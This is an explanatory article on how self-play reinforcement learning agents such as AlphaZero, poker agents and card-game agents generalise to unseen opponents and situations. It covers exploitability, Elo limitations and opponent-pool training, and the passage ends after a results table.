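# How agents trained by self-play generalise to unseen opponents and unfamiliar situations

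## Self-play training and the three kinds of unfamiliar test

Self-play trains an artificial agent with current or past copies of itself as opponents or partners. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error instead of imitating correct answers. Arthur Samuel applied the idea to checkers in the 1950s, and in the past decade it has produced programs that play Go, chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and poker better than any human. Self-play is appealing partly because it needs no teacher, since a copy of the agent is an evenly matched opponent at any level of skill. However, the agent meets only the opponents and situations that arise in these games. Separate tests are needed to measure how well it performs out-of-distribution, meaning with co-players, situations or tasks unlike those of its training.

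A policy is the rule an agent uses to assign a probability to each available action, given what it observes. A reward is a number the environment returns after an action. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, such as a single board game. In board games, the reward is typically 0 until the last move, which gives +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected total reward. When there is a second player, the reward for the same policy depends on who that player is. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the environment then appears to change for each learner while the others learn. In self-play, the other player is a copy of the agent.

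### One round of training

The standard example is DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights, but no human games. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move, which is the policy, and a value v, which estimates how the game will end.

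A round of training begins with play. The network guides the moves of both sides, with some noise so that the games differ. When a game ends, the rules give its result, z, and the program attaches that result as a label to the positions of the game. Next comes the update. The program draws positions from recent games and adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the quantity

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

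The squared term grows with the error in predicting the result. The sum over the moves a lowers the loss as the network's probabilities p approach π, the probabilities that a look-ahead search produced for the same position. The last term, with its constant c, keeps the weights from growing large. The updated network then plays new games against itself.

Self-play systems differ in how they replace the opponent. In AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero that played only Go, a new network had to win 55% of its games against the current best network before it could generate training games. AlphaZero uses the latest weights without this test. Other systems keep a pool of old copies and draw opponents from it.

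The π in the formula comes from tree search. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares search to the look-ahead that human players do in their heads, with an evaluation function that turns a position into a score. AlphaZero's version, Monte Carlo tree search, follows hundreds of continuations from the current position. At each branching point s it takes the move a with the largest

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

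where Q is the average value found behind that move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N counts visits, and the constant c here sets how much to explore. Moves that look good get visits, and so do plausible moves that the search has neglected. Suppose the network favours a move that wins a pawn. The search may turn up a dangerous reply, Q drops, and the visits go elsewhere. The final share of visits for each move is π, so the network learns from a better player than itself: itself plus search.

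Search makes the network a much stronger player. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) ran a self-play loop for two and a half days on a single eight-GPU machine and rated the result in Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. The network alone rated 1,658. With 100 searches a move it reached 2,456, and with 100,000 it reached 3,251. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that the network of KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, plays like a weak professional on its own and rates more than 600 points above the top human with 512 simulated continuations a move. Any report that an agent "generalises" should therefore state how much search it had. Search can correct the network's initial misjudgement of an unfamiliar position, but it relies on the network's values for positions further down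 the tree, which come from the same training games.

### Data that the agent makes itself

In self-play, the policy produces its own training data, whereas an image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023) describes how AlphaZero trains on the positions that its own games reach from the initial position. It picks moves at random, in proportion to search visits, only near the start of a game, and then plays the most-visited move. Many games end before they reach the deeper parts of the game tree.

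Chess openings show how self-play can narrow the range of positions an agent trains on. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) tracked the network's move preferences over a million training steps. At first, the network gave White's twenty possible opening moves about equal probability, an entropy of 4.32 bits. By the end, the entropy in three training runs had fallen to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, roughly equivalent to seven or eight equally likely moves. After both sides had advanced the king's pawn two squares, the network quickly came to favour advancing White's queen's pawn two squares as well, then switched almost as quickly to a knight move. Positions that follow a discarded move become scarce in new games, and the old examples soon disappear because training uses only the latest million positions. In 80% of games, the program also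 resigned as soon as its expected score fell to 5% or less, which made hopeless positions scarcer still.

As an agent learns to avoid a bad move, that move disappears from its self-play data. An opponent who plays the move anyway leads the agent into positions it last trained on when it was much weaker, or never trained on. Chance also affects which moves disappear. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, the agent put around 90% of the probability on one reply for Black in two of McGrath and colleagues' four training runs, and nearly as much on a different reply in the other two, although chess theory considers the replies about equally good.

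Some evidence suggests that the missing positions matter for strength. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) continued training a nearly converged 9×9 Go network in several ways. Ordinary self-play from the empty board brought no improvement. Restarting games from positions where the program's evaluation had been furthest from the eventual result raised its win rate against KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. The restart positions still came from the program's own games and searches, so the method makes better use of the program's experience without adding outside data.

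A network's starting weights also affect what its results show about self-play. Pure self-play starts from random weights, as in AlphaZero, but other systems start from a pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues include among these AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. Both first learned to imitate records of human games. If such an agent copes well with human opponents, this may be partly because it learned from human games, so the result is weak evidence of what self-play alone would have achieved.

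Pretraining does not have to involve people, and further self-play can undo some of what the network learned from it. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) took a chess network that had learned to imitate the searches of a self-play program, and used self-play to train it to play without search. A player without search reaches different positions from the ones in its training games, and self-play was meant to close that gap. But the policy collapsed onto a single line of play when nothing held it near its starting point. Its probability of producing the full solution to a mate-in-five problem fell to 7% of the starting network's. A penalty for dropping moves that the original network rated as promising prevented the collapse. Agents described as "trained by self-play" can therefore have very different backgrounds, so it helps to check which kind an experiment used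 before drawing conclusions from it.

### New co-players, new situations, new tasks

An agent can meet the unfamiliar in three ways. The cleanest way to tell them apart is to ask what the tester changed.

In a test with new co-players, the game and its starting position stay the same, but the agent plays with or against someone who was not a training partner. One example is Silver and colleagues' match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, then a champion chess program. Stockfish had played no part in the training and worked differently from AlphaZero. It used a hand-written evaluation function and searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80 thousand. AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games. This is good evidence of transfer to one strong opponent, but weaker evidence about opponents in general, because a strong player makes mostly sensible moves and the games presumably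 stayed near positions that self-play had covered. In cooperative games the new co-player is a partner, and researchers can test agents with new partners through cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

In a test of new situations, the goal stays the same, but the agent faces positions, rules or physical dynamics that its training did not include. For a simulated athlete, a change of dynamics could be a heavier ball or a more slippery floor. In Go, a good test is problem 120 of the collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*, first published in 1713, because its shapes hardly ever come up in ordinary games. According to *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, the trading firm behind KataGo, Go programs that were otherwise superhuman missed many of the problem's key moves, including KataGo. The developers then trained KataGo for a week with about 70% of its games starting from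 the problem and its variations, after which it could handle most of the tactics and even proposed new moves. Evidently the network had been able to learn these positions before, but ordinary self-play had not supplied them.

In a test on a new task, the goal itself changes. The word "general" in the title of Silver and colleagues' paper can mislead here. One algorithm mastered chess, shogi and Go, but the team trained a separate network for each game from random weights, so the result is about the training method. A test of the agent would fit the chess network with inputs and outputs for shogi and measure whether it learns shogi any faster than a network that starts from random weights.

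These shifts often occur together. An unusual opponent can steer the game into unusual positions, so an agent that loses to a new opponent may have failed because of the unfamiliar situation. A tester can check by having the agent play from the same positions against a copy of itself. Changing several things at once in training causes a similar problem. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports large gains for the self-play program Leela Chess Zero in games that it begins a knight down. The new training data combined the altered starting position with an opponent that emulated strong human play, so it is unclear from the gains which change mattered more. Also, a condition is no longer unfamiliar once an agent has trained on it. A good result then shows that the agent can adapt, which is different from coping without that training and usually easier.

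### Ratings earned among training partners

The usual progress chart for a self-play agent is a rising Elo curve. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, give the formula behind it. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, Elo predicts that i beats j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

The predictions depend only on the difference between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would leave them unchanged, so a rating has meaning only within the group of players that produced it. When that group consists of the agent's own earlier versions, the rating curve shows that later versions beat earlier ones. Every opponent is a training partner, every game starts where training games start, and there is only one task, so the rating cannot measure any of the three shifts.

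*Impartial Games* (2022) applied AlphaZero's method to Nim, a game of taking counters from heaps. No rated Nim program existed, so each new agent started at 1,000 points and earned its rating by playing its stored predecessors. Ratings generally rose over the course of training.

Such a number can mislead even as a measure of strength within the group. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single ranking fits, and a learner can keep going round this cycle, beating its latest predecessor each time. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that cycles of three or more networks occurred regularly in training runs of Leela Zero on a 7×7 Go board. Leela Zero's official ratings on the full board, which came only from matches against the previous best network, were also somewhat inflated, although matches against other opponents confirmed that it was improving.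 *ShuttleArena* (2026), on simulated badminton, warns that a policy can be strong against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style.

Near-copies, which make up most of a self-play group, distort Elo ratings in a different way. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the group, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, because the many close games against B outweigh the few lopsided games between A and C.

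Testing against outside opponents helps, but an agent's rating still depends on the group it plays. Miłosz and colleagues cite a chess network that was rated 2,895 against humans online, while the same network was rated 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs.

A rating is also an average, so an opponent that always beats the agent but accounts for only one game in a hundred lowers the agent's overall score by at most one percentage point. Exploitability measures how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a strategy than against equilibrium play, however rarely the agent meets such an opponent.

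## What equilibrium play guarantees against any opponent

Two-player zero-sum games have strategies whose exploitability is zero. An agent that plays one of them will score at least as well on average against any opponent, including one that nobody imagined during training, as it would against perfect play. This guarantee is the best theoretical reason to expect self-play to generalise to new opponents, but it depends on several conditions, and trained agents meet some of them only approximately.

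### The minimax theorem

Let u(x, y) be player 1's average score when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2 scores −u(x, y). Strategies can involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs with a random third of weak hands. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite game of this type has a value, v, such that

max_x min_y u(x, y) = v = min_y max_x u(x, y)

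On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 then picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first and player 1 replies. Committing first is no disadvantage as long as the players may randomise. *The Minimax Theorem* (Daskalakis, 2017) derives this result from linear programming, which also provides an efficient way to compute the strategies.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose x\* and y\* form an equilibrium. Player 2 cannot gain by switching from y\* to some other strategy y, and in a zero-sum game player 1 loses only what player 2 gains. So, for every y,

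u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) = v

The equality holds because player 1 cannot gain by switching from x\* against y\* either, so no strategy guarantees player 1 more than u(x\*, y\*). The argument holds even if the opponent is unskilled, irrational or unfamiliar.

The same reasoning shows that equilibria in these games are interchangeable. Suppose two separate training runs find two different equilibria, (x\*, y\*) and (x′, y′). Then

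u(x\*, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y\*) ≤ u(x\*, y\*)

Each step changes one player's strategy and holds because one of the two pairs is an equilibrium. For example, in the first step, y\* is player 2's best reply to x\*, so replacing it with y′ cannot lower player 1's payoff. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Therefore, x\* and y′ also form an equilibrium, although they never trained together.

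### The exploitability formula and its bound

For a strategy x of player 1, exploitability is the gap between the value of the game and the score against a best response:

e(x) = v − min_y u(x, y)

Rearranged, this gives u(x, y) ≥ v − e(x) for every y. A strategy with exploitability e therefore scores at least the game's value minus e against every opponent, seen or unseen. In poker, this worst-case opponent knows how the agent would play any hand but does not see the hand it holds, as one researcher explains in MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026).

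In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. Against an opponent who always plays paper, the player wins with scissors and loses with rock, for an average of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 a round. The average is 0 against constant rock and 0.1 against constant scissors. Constant paper is therefore the worst case, and the player's exploitability is 0.1.

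Self-play results would not reveal this flaw. Two copies of the 40/30/30 player average 0 against each other, but so do two copies of a player who always chooses rock, even though that player has the maximum exploitability of 1. The uniform mix, which plays each move a third of the time, averages 0 against everyone, so its exploitability is 0.

Published figures use different conventions. For a pair of strategies, one for each seat, researchers usually start from

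max_x′ u(x′, y) − min_y′ u(x, y′)

This is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The value v cancels out, so the sum can be computed without knowing it. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) halves the sum in its main definition, but not in the description of its software. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) averages over all n players. Two 40/30/30 players have an exploitability of 0.2 if the individual values are summed and 0.1 if they are averaged.

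Average exploitability can also be split unevenly between players. If the average is 0.1 for two players, one might have an exploitability of 0 and the other 0.2. In general, an average of ε guarantees only that no player's exploitability exceeds nε, where n is the number of players. The bound is tighter for an agent that plays both seats of a two-player game equally often, because its expected loss per game is at most ε.

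### When the guarantee fails

The proof needs zero-sum payoffs because, in a zero-sum game, player 1 loses nothing from a switch that gains player 2 nothing. When the players share interests, a switch can hurt both. In an example from *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023), two players each choose a or b, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. One self-play run may settle on a and another on b. Both outcomes are equilibria with the highest possible score, but they are not interchangeable, because players from different runs score 0 together. Real games can have the same problem. In a version of the strategy game Diplomacy, an agent trained by self-play did well against copies of itself and poorly against human-like agents.

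The guarantee fails with three players, even when the payoffs still sum to zero. MacQueen and Wright show this with a game they call Offense-Defense. Player 0 can relax or defend, while players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the other two attack each other, since their attacks cancel out and everyone scores 0. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would win some amount β from player 0 and lose β to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch, each wins β and player 0 loses 2β. Equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who changes strategy alone. Player 0 could have guaranteed a score of 0 by defending, but it has no reason to learn this in self-play while the other two are attacking each other.

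Games with more than two players can also have several equilibria. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) points out that if an agent plays its strategy from one equilibrium and the others play theirs from another, the combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. The agent then has no guarantee that its strategy is good.

Still, self-play has produced agents that beat professionals at multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright suggest an explanation, which is that some multiplayer games behave almost like a collection of two-player zero-sum games, one for each pair of players. They define a strategy's vulnerability as the score when everyone plays the strategies learned in self-play, minus the worst score when the others may play something else. For n players they prove that

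vulnerability ≤ (n − 1)γ + 2δ

δ is the largest error from replacing the real payoffs with sums of pairwise ones, and γ is the most a player could gain by deviating in any single pairwise game. Offense-Defense is exactly a sum of pairwise games, so its δ is 0. Its γ is β, so the bound correctly allows a loss of 2β.

They then tested the idea on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. Among strategies learned by self-play, δ averaged 0.009 and γ 0.004, and the resulting bound was about 2.5 times the measured vulnerability. Both numbers were much higher in a toy version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where self-play strategies do badly with partners they didn't train with. The poker result covers only opponents that also learned by self-play. Full-size Texas hold'em is too large to check this way, so the explanation remains a conjecture for that game.

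Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee has two more conditions. The first is that training must come close to an equilibrium. The bound is v − e, so a small error e does little harm, but a bound with a large e guarantees very little. Trained adversaries have beaten superhuman Go programs. Because Go meets all the other conditions, these losses show that the programs are far from equilibrium.

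The other condition is that the game must stay the same. Suppose a win with rock starts to count double. The uniform mix now loses an average of a third of a point per round to constant rock, because it loses 2 points when it plays scissors, wins 1 point when it plays paper, and plays each a third of the time. The new equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Changing the starting position can have a similar effect. The guarantee covers anything an opponent can do from the normal start, but a tester might set up a position that the agent's own moves would always avoid. An equilibrium strategy can play badly from that position without losing anything in the original game.

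### How close training comes

Self-play can cycle through strategies, as from rock to paper to scissors, instead of settling on an equilibrium. Such cycles are common in games with hidden information, because the best way to play often involves randomising. Many researchers therefore turned to game-theory algorithms for imperfect-information games, in which players cannot see everything or have to move simultaneously.

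Methods for finding an equilibrium fall into three main families. Fictitious play trains each new agent against the average of all earlier ones. Double oracle keeps a set of earlier agents, finds an equilibrium for the smaller game of choosing among them, and trains a new agent against that mixture. Counterfactual regret minimisation tracks how much better other actions would have done at each decision point and adjusts the strategy there. In theory, all three converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but versions that use neural networks lose some of their advantages. For instance, neural versions of the first two need a full round of reinforcement learning for each new agent.

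Rudolph and colleagues compared these methods with policy gradient methods, general-purpose algorithms that raise the probability of actions with better-than-average results. One of these, magnetic mirror descent, chooses its next policy π to maximise

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The first term is the expected value of the actions π selects. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, such as one that picks all actions equally often. This keeps the agent from becoming predictable. The third term keeps the new policy near the current one, π_t. The constants α and η set the strength of the two penalties. The widely used algorithm PPO has counterparts to all three terms, so Rudolph and colleagues suspected that it would also do well if properly tuned.

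They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability in five games: Liar's Dice, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which the opponent's moves are hidden. These games have between 6 million and 27 million information states, meaning distinct combinations of what a player has seen and done. Leduc poker, the usual benchmark, has 936. They tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms in each game, then retrained the best five settings from new random starts, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

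Overall, the policy gradient methods had lower exploitability than any of the game-theoretic methods. The double oracle method did especially badly. In the four board games, at least half of its settings ended with an exploitability of 0.98 or more, where 1 means that a best response wins every game. The policy gradient methods needed an unusually strong push towards randomness. The best values for its strength were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas popular libraries default to between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why PPO had looked weak in earlier comparisons.

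Rudolph and colleagues leave the question open. They tested only one algorithm from each game-theoretic family, four of the five games are similar, and preliminary experiments suggested that exploitability would keep falling after 10 million steps. The results are still relevant to generalisation because three of the games have more information states than there were training steps, so an agent with low exploitability must be playing reasonably well in many states it never visited in training.

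Fan and Farina reduced exploitability further by removing a source of noise from training. PPO updates a policy using estimates of each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. The standard estimator uses the rest of the sampled game, so randomness in later actions adds noise to the estimate. When an agent learns alone, this noise usually fades as its policy becomes less random. In an imperfect-information game it persists, because the equilibrium strategy is itself random.

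Fan and Farina's example is matching pennies, in which player 1 wins 1 point if two hidden coins match and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium player 2 shows heads half the time, so choosing heads has an advantage of 0 for player 1. Yet the standard estimate is +1 or −1, depending on player 2's coin. Their estimator uses a network that predicts the value of each action with full knowledge of the game. It subtracts the predicted effect of later random choices, so with perfect predictions the estimate here would be 0 every time.

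They tested the method on Liar's Dice, Abrupt Dark Hex and Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. In the last two, moves are hidden and a player who tries an occupied cell loses the turn. In one set of runs with their standard settings, the method's exact exploitability was between 0.079 and 0.092, compared with 0.111 to 0.139 for four tuned policy gradient methods. In Liar's Dice, where every game ends in a win or a loss, 0.092 means an adversary who knew the policy perfectly would win about 55% of its games.

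This is close to equilibrium, but exact methods get much closer. In tests by Rudolph and colleagues, solvers that store a separate strategy for every information state reached exploitabilities of about 0.0006 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, more than a hundred times lower than those of the network-trained agents. The remaining weakness therefore comes from learning with a network rather than from the games.

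In larger games nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, so researchers rely on matches. Fan and Farina's agent played a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against Slumbot, a strong poker program. It won an average of 33 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hand, with an uncertainty of 19 thousandths. Fan and Farina do not consider this a decisive win, and even a decisive win would not have established a limit on how much a different opponent could win against the agent.

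### Exploiting weak opponents

Equilibrium play is safe, but it can fail to exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform mix only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, whereas constant paper would win every round. A partial shift, such as playing paper 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, gains an average of 0.1 points a round against constant rock but could lose 0.1 a round to constant scissors. Shifting further towards paper increases the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

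3×3 Dark Hex, one of the hidden-move games, is an even more extreme case. Rudolph and colleagues found that the first player can always force a win, which means equilibrium play guarantees the second player nothing better than a loss. Every second-player strategy, including random moves, has an exploitability of zero, so exploitability cannot show which one would do best against an opponent who makes mistakes.

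Equilibrium players do better in most games than in these two. Rock-paper-scissors is unusual because every move does equally well against the uniform mix. In poker, weak players often make choices that lose money even to an opponent who is not trying to exploit them. *Securing Equal Share* notes that people deviate a lot from equilibrium in complex games, so equilibrium agents often beat them in two-player zero-sum games. But an agent that recognised its opponent's habits could win more.

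Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, built a poker agent to do this by extending AlphaHoldem, a self-play agent that treats each hand as if it were the first. AlphaExploitem also receives a record of all completed hands against the current opponent. One part of its network summarises each past hand and another combines the summaries. The agent then uses the result, along with the cards and betting in the current hand, to make its next decision.

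The agent trained against opponents from three pools. The first was a league of its strongest past versions, from which it learned sound play. The second was a set of scripted weak players, such as one that almost always raises and one that nearly always folds, whose habits it could learn to exploit. The third was a wider range of its past versions, which could also adapt to the hands they had seen. The researchers then tested it on scripted players it had never faced, in two-player Leduc poker and in Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck.

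The table gives average winnings per hand. The paper treats chips and big blinds as the same unit. The last column averages the paper's figures for the most anyone could win from each opponent with full knowledge of that opponent's strategy.

| Opponents | Equilibrium play | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem, full history | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, from training | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
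| Leduc, unseen | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |
| Kuhn, from training | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, unseen | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Against unseen players, AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as equilibrium play in both games. Without the history, the agent did no better against these players than equilibrium play, so the history accounted for nearly all of the gain. Murgoci and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to recognise general types of player rather than individual players.

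The agent won a smaller share of the maximum possible winnings against unseen players than against familiar ones. Its share fell from about 72% to 60% in Leduc poker and from about 94% to 49% in Kuhn poker. Its total Leduc winnings were similar against both groups, but the unseen players were easier to exploit. The unseen players were new combinations or variations of styles from training, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the constant raiser, so these results only cover transfer to fairly similar opponents.

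It is less clear how much safety AlphaExploitem gave up. Murgoci and colleagues had it play against an equilibrium strategy in Leduc poker, and it nearly broke even. This suggests general competence but does not measure exploitability, because in rock-paper-scissors a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against the uniform mix. They did not report how much a best response could win from the agent. An opponent might fake a weakness, wait for the agent to adapt and then punish the adaptation. None of the scripted test players could do this, since almost all had fixed strategies and the one exception, in Kuhn poker, alternated between two styles every 50 hands regardless of what the agent did.

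## Overfitting to training opponents, and the effect of a wider opponent pool

AlphaExploitem drew its training opponents from three pools, while plain self-play uses only the current version of the agent. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the training of many game-playing systems as two nested loops. The inner loop improves a policy by playing it against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop sets which opponents are in the pool and how often each one plays. Systems differ mainly in the outer loop. In theory, a wider pool should make an agent more robust against unseen opponents, but experiments comparing pools have produced conflicting results.

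### Cycles in rock-paper-scissors

A game is non-transitive if its strategies can form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Self-play against the latest version may make no progress in such a game, but it makes steady progress in a transitive game, because a new version that beats the previous one also beats everything the previous one could beat.

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts with rock and always switches to the move that beats its current one. It moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, so its fourth version is as exploitable as its first.

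Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, instead answers the average of all past moves. After rock, the best response is paper. The average is then half rock and half paper, and paper is again the best response, because it beats rock and ties with itself. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well. If the learner switches moves whenever there is such a tie, its first twelve moves are

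R, P, P, S, S, S, R, R, R, P, P, P

That makes four rocks, five papers and three scissors. A best response to this mixture gains only 1/12 of a point per round. With this tie-breaking rule, the exploitability of the average after n moves is exactly 1/n, so it shrinks towards zero.

However, only the average policy converges. The learner's latest move is still a single predictable choice, and an opponent who knew the move in advance would win every time. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the original fictitious self-play kept a separate record of the agent's past behaviour to learn an average policy from. Many newer systems instead pick old versions at random as opponents and keep training one neural network. The final network is then closer to the latest response than to the average, so the convergence result does not directly apply to it.

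### Choosing among past opponents

Picking uniformly from the whole history also wastes training time. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that many old versions are too weak or too strong to teach the learner much. One compromise is to pick only from the most recent part of the history. Another is prioritised fictitious self-play, which AlphaStar used. It picks each opponent with a probability proportional to f(x), where x is the learner's win rate against that opponent. Two common choices are

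f(x) = (1 − x)^p and f(x) = x(1 − x)

The left-hand rule gives more games to opponents that beat the learner more often, and this effect is stronger for larger p. The right-hand rule gives more games to evenly matched opponents. In a pool of three opponents that the learner beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the left-hand rule with p = 1 gives them about 7%, 33% and 60% of the games. The right-hand rule gives them about 21%, 58% and 21%.

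A league also trains the opponents in the pool. AlphaStar's league trained several agents at once, including some whose only purpose was to find weaknesses in the main agents. Double oracle, described earlier, also selects which strategies to add to its pool. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool starts with rock, it adds paper and then scissors, and the equilibrium of the three is the uniform mix. Some papers use "league" more loosely for any pool that includes frozen copies of the learner.

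Developers can also combine these methods with ordinary self-play. OpenAI Five, which reached superhuman play in the team video game Dota 2, trained against both its current policy and past versions of itself.

### Measuring dependence on training opponents

Joint policy correlation, from *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), was an early way to measure how far agents depend on the co-players they trained with. Researchers repeat the same training several times and then test the agents in cross-play. For two players, the average scores form a grid. The diagonal contains pairs that trained together, and all other cells contain pairs of strangers. If D is the average score on the diagonal and O the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is

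(D − O) / D

For example, if pairs average 20 points with their training partners and 15 with strangers, the loss is 25%. The grid gains a dimension for each extra player, so five runs of a four-player game give 625 combinations, of which only five consist of players from a single run. The measure works for partners as well as opponents, as long as scores are not negative. Its main limitation is that the strangers all learned by the same method and may share the same weaknesses, so a small loss is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a different kind of player.

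Testing agents against held-out opponents, which are not used in training, can reveal these shared weaknesses. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two networks against each other in a game on a 10×10 grid. Players claim tiles by moving over them and can lock a tile permanently, and whoever holds the most tiles after 250 steps wins. One network won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50% throughout, so the training results did not show this decline.

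Singh describes the two networks as having reached an equilibrium between narrow specialists. They cannot have reached an equilibrium of the win-or-lose game, because that game is symmetric and zero-sum, so an equilibrium player would win at least as often as it lost against any opponent. Training also rewarded claiming and locking tiles, so the networks were learning a slightly different game.

Replacing the learning opponent with the random player in 20% of training games raised the agent's win rate against the random player to an average of 77.1% over ten runs. This shows that the agent had stopped forgetting how to beat the random player, but it does not show that the agent could beat unseen opponents, because the random player was now a training opponent.

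*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested strategies against familiar and held-out opponents in a capture-the-flag game with simulated boats. Rather than training a network, the system had a language model repeatedly rewrite a strategy's code, and kept versions that scored well against a pool of opponents. An existing method, ShinkaEvolve, used a fixed pool, and its strategies won 78.0% of games against five opponents from the pool but only 34.2% against five held-out ones. The paper's own method, FAMOU, added each new champion to the pool, and its win rate fell much less, from 74.3% to 61.7%.

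The wider pool probably explains only part of the improvement. FAMOU also gave extra weight to the hardest opponent and played more games to confirm which strategies were best. When the researchers removed one feature at a time, removing the extra games lowered the overall score more than removing the champions from the pool did, but they ran each test only once.

### Alpha-Kitten

Ananda Kumar (2026) made the most extensive of these comparisons in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, training agents to play the two-player version of Exploding Kittens. In this card game, a player who draws the Exploding Kitten without holding a Defuse card loses. Players can skip draws, force extra turns on the opponent or cancel the opponent's moves. Neither player can see the other's hand, and luck plays a large part.

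Ananda Kumar compared five training recipes. In four, the agent first learned to copy six teachers, and in the fifth, recipe D, it started from random weights. Each agent then played 1.25 million games against a pool of opponents. The pool began with fixed opponents, which never learned, and gained a frozen snapshot of the agent every 10,000 games. The system chose 70% of opponents by the rule that favours even matches and the rest at random. As snapshots accumulated, fixed opponents made up less of the training.

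Recipe A-plus slowed this decline. It matched recipe A except that at least 40% of opponent choices had to come from the fixed opponents, which included the teachers, a rule-based bot and a player that moved at random. In the last tenth of training, fixed opponents accounted for 58–60% of A-plus's games, compared with about 30% for the two B recipes and 3% for D. There is no figure for recipe A because it was trained before this share was measured.

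The evaluation took 1,326,300 games. The ten best versions from each recipe played in a 50-agent tournament, and the top 20 then played a playoff with 2,000 games per pair. Those 20 also played four opponents from outside the tournament: the random player, the rule-based bot and two language models, Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B. The language models received the same information as the agents, as text. In the table, a low score for the language models means the recipe did well against them, and a playoff rank of 1 is best.

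| Recipe | Teachers | Agents in playoff | Language models' score | Win rate against random player | Win rate against rule-based bot | Average playoff rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | Five algorithms and rule-based bot | 3 | 7.3% | 93.9% | 97.3% | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | Six versions of one algorithm, GRPO | 9 | 11.6% | 89.6% | 93.2% | 5.4 |
| D | None | 2 | 12.4% | 90.2% | 94.8% | 10.0 |
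| B-ppo | Six versions of one algorithm, PPO | 1 | 13.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| A | Five algorithms and rule-based bot | 5 | 14.8% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.0 |

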